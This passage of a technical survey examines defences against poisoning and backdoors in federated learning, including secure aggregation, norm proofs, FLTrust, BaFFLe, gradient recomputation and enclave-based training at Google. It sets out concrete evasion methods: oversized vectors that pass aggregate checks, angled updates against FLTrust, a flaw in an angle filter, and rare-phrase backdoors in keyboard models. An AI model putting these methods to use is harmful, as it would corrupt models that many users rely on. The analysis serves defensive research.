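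Even a tailored test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. The adaptive attack on DnC used a few fixed directions, and BAPerturb caused far more damage because it was not limited in this way.

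## Deployed systems and defences that use more than the updates

Almost every defence discussed so far requires the server to see each client's update. The operators of some of the largest deployed systems hide individual updates from their own servers to protect users' privacy.

### What production servers do

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that applications used only plain averaging in practice, citing systems at Google, Apple and the Chinese bank WeBank. The accuracy lost with robust aggregators explains only part of this. In their comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Krum reached 47% accuracy and plain averaging 87%, but norm clipping and trimmed mean did as well as plain averaging.

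Secure aggregation is another obstacle to filtering because it hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Two clients with the updates 3 and 5 and the random number 100 would send 103 and −95. The server can't recover either update from these numbers, but it can add them to get the correct sum, 8. Daly, Eichner and colleagues report in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that Google uses secure aggregation to train Gboard's language models and Android's text selection, with thousands of clients per round.

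A server that sees only the sum cannot run Krum, minimum-diameter averaging, FLAME or FLDetector. Cryptographers have built versions of Multi-Krum that work on hidden updates, but the distances and comparisons they need take a lot of computation, as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) note in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. Another option is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. Code in an enclave could in principle apply any filter. Meta's system combines updates inside an enclave, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

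Google also uses clipping, but for privacy. In its differentially private training, clients clip their updates and the server adds noise to the sum. Daly and colleagues (2024) count more than thirty Gboard language models launched this way, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. If every client clips, the privacy guarantee also limits attackers. One device can multiply the probability of any outcome, such as a model with a particular backdoor, by roughly $e^\varepsilon$ at most. This limit is 2.7 for the most private model and about 880,000 for the least private, which could make a one-in-a-million outcome likely. For ten devices together, the limit is about 21,000 even for the most private model. These are worst cases, and one clipped update among thousands will usually have far less effect.

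Secure aggregation makes clipping hard to enforce. The server never sees individual vectors, so it has to rely on each phone's software to clip them, and an attacker may have modified that software. Without a further check, the system is as exposed to such an attacker as plain averaging. The server could discard any round whose average is too long, but this limits only the combined result, so a single attacker can still send a very long vector. Suppose 6,500 phones take part, the honest average has length 1, and the server accepts averages up to length 1.5. An attacker who roughly knows the honest average can send a vector of length 16,250 in the opposite direction. The resulting average passes the check because its length is 1.5, but it points in the opposite direction to the honest average.

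All the optimised attacks in the earlier sections ran in simulations, and neither of the Google papers describes one on a live system. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an operator cannot examine a suspicious update under secure aggregation, and a company that discovered an attack might not publish it.

The lack of reports is better evidence about untargeted attacks than about backdoors. Before release, operators can compare a new model with the current one on real users. Daly and colleagues (2026) describe such a trial of an English Gboard model, with 3.5 million devices in each arm, that measured typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. A badly damaged model would probably fail such a trial, but a backdoor that changes the suggestion after one rare phrase would hardly affect either measure.

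### Proving the length of a hidden update

A client can prove that its update is short enough without revealing it. *RoFL* (2021) presents a protocol in which the client sends a commitment to each parameter $w$ of its update,

$$C = g^{w} h^{r},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a random number that hides $w$. The client cannot later claim that $C$ contains a different value. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so the server can still add up the updates. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement about the hidden values is true but reveals nothing else about them.

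The protocol can limit the size of each parameter or the Euclidean length of the whole update. For a per-parameter limit $B$, the client proves that each parameter lies in the permitted range. For a length limit, the client must also commit to the squares of the parameters and prove bounds on them. The per-parameter limit allows much longer updates. An update with all $d$ parameters at the limit has length $B\sqrt d$, or $1000B$ for a million parameters. The reversed sign vectors used against norm clipping are updates of this kind. The server can set the limit from an update that it computes on public data, or from a median.

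According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the size of this type of proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of values it covers, but the time to produce and check it grows in proportion to that number. Going from a thousand parameters to a million therefore roughly doubles the size of the proof and multiplies the computation by a thousand. The client must also send a commitment for every parameter.

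*PINE* (2023) addresses systems that split each update into random-looking shares and send them to different servers. The shares add up to the update, but no server can learn the update from its share alone. The servers calculate modulo a prime number, which can make a long vector look short. For example, the vector (10, 1) has a squared length of 101, which is 0 modulo 101. The protocol prevents this by checking that the vector's dot products with a few random vectors are small. A vector long enough for its squared length to wrap around would almost certainly fail this check.

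In typical settings, this check adds a small fraction to the communication needed to share the update. An earlier protocol verified the length only approximately and might accept vectors 50 times as long as the limit. With vectors that long, 0.1% of clients would have as much influence as 5% would under an exact limit.

A norm proof shows only that an update's norm is within the limit, so an attacker can scale its malicious update down to the limit and produce a valid proof. With ordinary clipping, the server does this scaling. Norm proofs are still valuable because they let a system with secure aggregation enforce the limit on each client's update that is assumed in simulations of norm clipping.

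### A trusted reference

The server can also compare updates with something that the clients do not control. In FLTrust, it computes its own update $u_0$ on a small, clean dataset and gives each client a trust score,

$$T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(u_i,u_0)\big).$$

It rescales every update to the length of $u_0$ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores. A client whose update points away from the reference has no influence, so directly reversing the gradient no longer works.

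An attacker can still push sideways. Suppose that it knows $u_0$ and sends an update at an angle $\theta$ to it. The update has weight $\cos\theta$ and a sideways component proportional to $\sin\theta$, so its sideways contribution is

$$\cos\theta\,\sin\theta = \tfrac12\sin 2\theta,$$

which is largest at 45 degrees. With ten attackers among 50 clients, and honest updates so noisy that each has a cosine of only 0.2 with the reference, the attackers have a trust score of 0.71 each and 47% of the total weight. If the honest clients' sideways components cancel out, the average moves 0.44 times the length of $u_0$ along the reference and 0.33 times in the attackers' chosen direction.

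This is an upper estimate, because a real attacker would have to estimate the reference from its own data. It suggests that FLTrust should resist attempts to reverse training better than it resists backdoors, which don't need to reverse it. XFED's poor results against FLTrust in the previous section are consistent with this. The clean dataset must resemble the clients' data, or the server will give honest clients with unusual data little or no weight.

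Published claims that attackers have broken FLTrust should be read with some caution. Yang and colleagues list FLTrust among the defences defeated by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack but give no figures for that result. When they repeat Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's comparison, they cover seven other aggregators but not FLTrust.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) combines a trusted reference with zero-knowledge proofs. The server trains a reference model on clean data, and each client proves that its model is within a certain Euclidean distance of the reference and has a high enough cosine similarity to it. Clients need the reference and both thresholds to construct their proofs, so the server sends these out every round, which lets an attacker know exactly which models will pass.

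The cosine condition may add little, because it compares whole models, which change only slightly in one round. If a model's distance from the reference is at most 1% of the reference's length, the cosine between them is at least 0.99995. The distance limit must also be loose enough to accept honest clients. If an honest update is as long as the server's own update $u_0$ and has a cosine of 0.2 with it, the resulting models are about $1.26\lVert u_0\rVert$ apart. A limit that accepts this client also accepts a model displaced by $-0.26u_0$ from the starting point, which moves training backwards.

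### Testing the model

BaFFLe tests the global model rather than the individual updates, so it can work with secure aggregation. Clients check each new global model on their own data, and the server rejects it if its pattern of errors has changed suspiciously. To pass this check, the attacker must keep the model's behaviour normal on honest clients' data, as a good backdoor already does.

Yang and colleagues tested BaFFLe against attackers who could not see the benign gradients. Their tailored attack reached a backdoor accuracy of 90% on Fashion-MNIST, 79% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on FEMNIST. Their agnostic attack reached 78%, 64% and 84% on the same datasets. Main-task accuracy was the same as without an attack in every case, so there was little for a test on clean images to detect. The meaning of "tailored" is unclear here because BaFFLe has no rule for accepting individual updates. Results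 for the same attacks without BaFFLe would show whether it reduced backdoor accuracy.

CRFL aims to guarantee robustness rather than test for attacks, but under the agnostic attack it certified no trigger norm above 0.0035. The certified norm rose with more clients, because they diluted the attack, and fell with more training rounds. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, CRFL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64% even without an attack, 23 points below plain averaging, and it needed more memory on the clients.

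### Recomputing a sample of the work

If everyone has access to the training data, participants can check one another's gradients directly. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol for volunteers who pool their computers to train a model on public data, without a trusted server. Each step works roughly as follows:

1. A public random seed determines which training examples each participant must use.
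2. Each participant computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that prevents later changes.
3. The participants combine the gradients with centred clipping.
4. A joint random draw, which no participant can predict or control, appoints validators and decides whose gradient each one recomputes.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation. They ban the cheat or, if the accusation was false, the accuser.

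This removes the tolerance that all the optimised attacks exploit. Each seed has only one correct gradient, so any shift is a violation, even one of a tenth of a standard deviation. The attacker can only hope to avoid inspection, and clipping limits the damage done before an inspection catches the attack.

The main experiment trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 16 computers, 7 of them malicious, with one validator per step. Malicious validators never reported anyone. If the draw is uniform, an honest validator checks one of the seven attackers with probability

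$$\frac{9}{16}\cdot\frac{7}{15}\approx 26\%$$

in the first step of an attack. Repeating the calculation as the attackers dwindle gives an average of about 37 steps to ban all seven if they cheat constantly. Gorbunov and colleagues report that it usually took fewer than 150. A more cautious attacker would last longer but gain nothing overall, because each malicious computer can cheat only about 27 times on average before an honest validator catches it at the initial rate.

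With strong clipping, one validator was enough for the model to recover from every attack tested except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. Without attackers, the protocol with strong clipping reduced accuracy by only 0.6%. New participants must compute correct gradients for some time before their work counts, so an attacker with many fake identities needs enough computing power to do this for each one.

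An attacker could wait until the last few steps of training, when a ban comes too late. The experiments do not cover this case, since their attacks started after 1,000 or 10,000 of 25,000 steps, though clipping would limit the damage from a few steps. More fundamentally, validators need the training data. This rules the method out for most federated learning, because a phone's owner will not share private messages so that strangers can check a gradient. Recomputing gradients also does not help if the shared data are already poisoned.

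### Verifying the server and moving the training

Lesaignoux and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to check the server instead of the clients. Clients publish commitments to their model weights and send the weights themselves to the server. The server calculates the cosine similarity between each client's weights and the average, rejects clients below a public threshold and averages the rest. It then proves that it did this correctly on all the submissions, without revealing which clients it rejected.

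A dishonest server can therefore no longer drop or replace updates unnoticed. A malicious client still has to pass an angle filter with a known threshold, but it gets no direct feedback on whether its update passed. In tests on FEMNIST with 30 clients, the filter classified every client correctly under five of six attacks, including Min-Max. Under Min-Sum, the share of correct decisions fell from 91% with 10% malicious clients to 81% with 40%. Across three datasets, the attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, about the same as with the coordinate-wise median (2.8).

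None of those attacks was tailored to the new rule, which appears to have a weakness. Clients submit the direction and length of their weights separately, and the filter checks only the direction. The server restores the lengths before averaging, and the protocol as printed limits them only enough to prevent arithmetic overflow. At the threshold of 0.903 used in the timing tests, a vector may deviate by 25 degrees from the average, so its component perpendicular to the average can be 43% of its length. An attacker could stay within that angle and send a very long vector. Requiring clients to prove that their vectors' norms are bounded would prevent this.

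At the scales tested, the proofs take minutes to generate and check and occupy hundreds of megabytes. Their size grows with the number of clients times the number of parameters. These demands may be acceptable for a group of hospitals, but not for millions of phones.

Enclaves can also constrain the clients. Intel's OpenFL runs client code inside them, so the server can check which program produced an update before accepting it. Google has gone further and moved Gboard's training off the phones, as Daly and colleagues (2026) describe. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Enclaves on Google's servers run the whole training process and can decrypt the data only for programs listed in a public log.

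Because the enclave computes the gradients, an attacker who controls phones can upload false data but cannot write an update directly. This limits the attacker to gradients that some set of training examples could produce. The enclave can clip those gradients whatever the phone's software does. The program can also limit how much data each phone contributes, which Shejwalkar and colleagues found highly effective against untargeted data poisoning.

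The new system also gives attackers less control over how often their devices take part. In an earlier training run for a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and the server was more likely to select phones that were available often or when few others were. If an attacker had controlled 0.1% of the available phones and kept them plugged in and connected, those phones could have made up as much as 0.42% of the contributors. With the enclaves, Google collected 17.8 million uploads for the same kind of model and used all of them equally often.

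Google built the system to protect privacy, and Daly and colleagues (2026) report no poisoning tests. They acknowledge that current enclaves have known security weaknesses. Even perfectly secure hardware could not verify that uploaded text is genuine. If several thousand phones submitted messages in which the same rare phrase preceded the same word, the enclave would train the model to suggest that word after that phrase.
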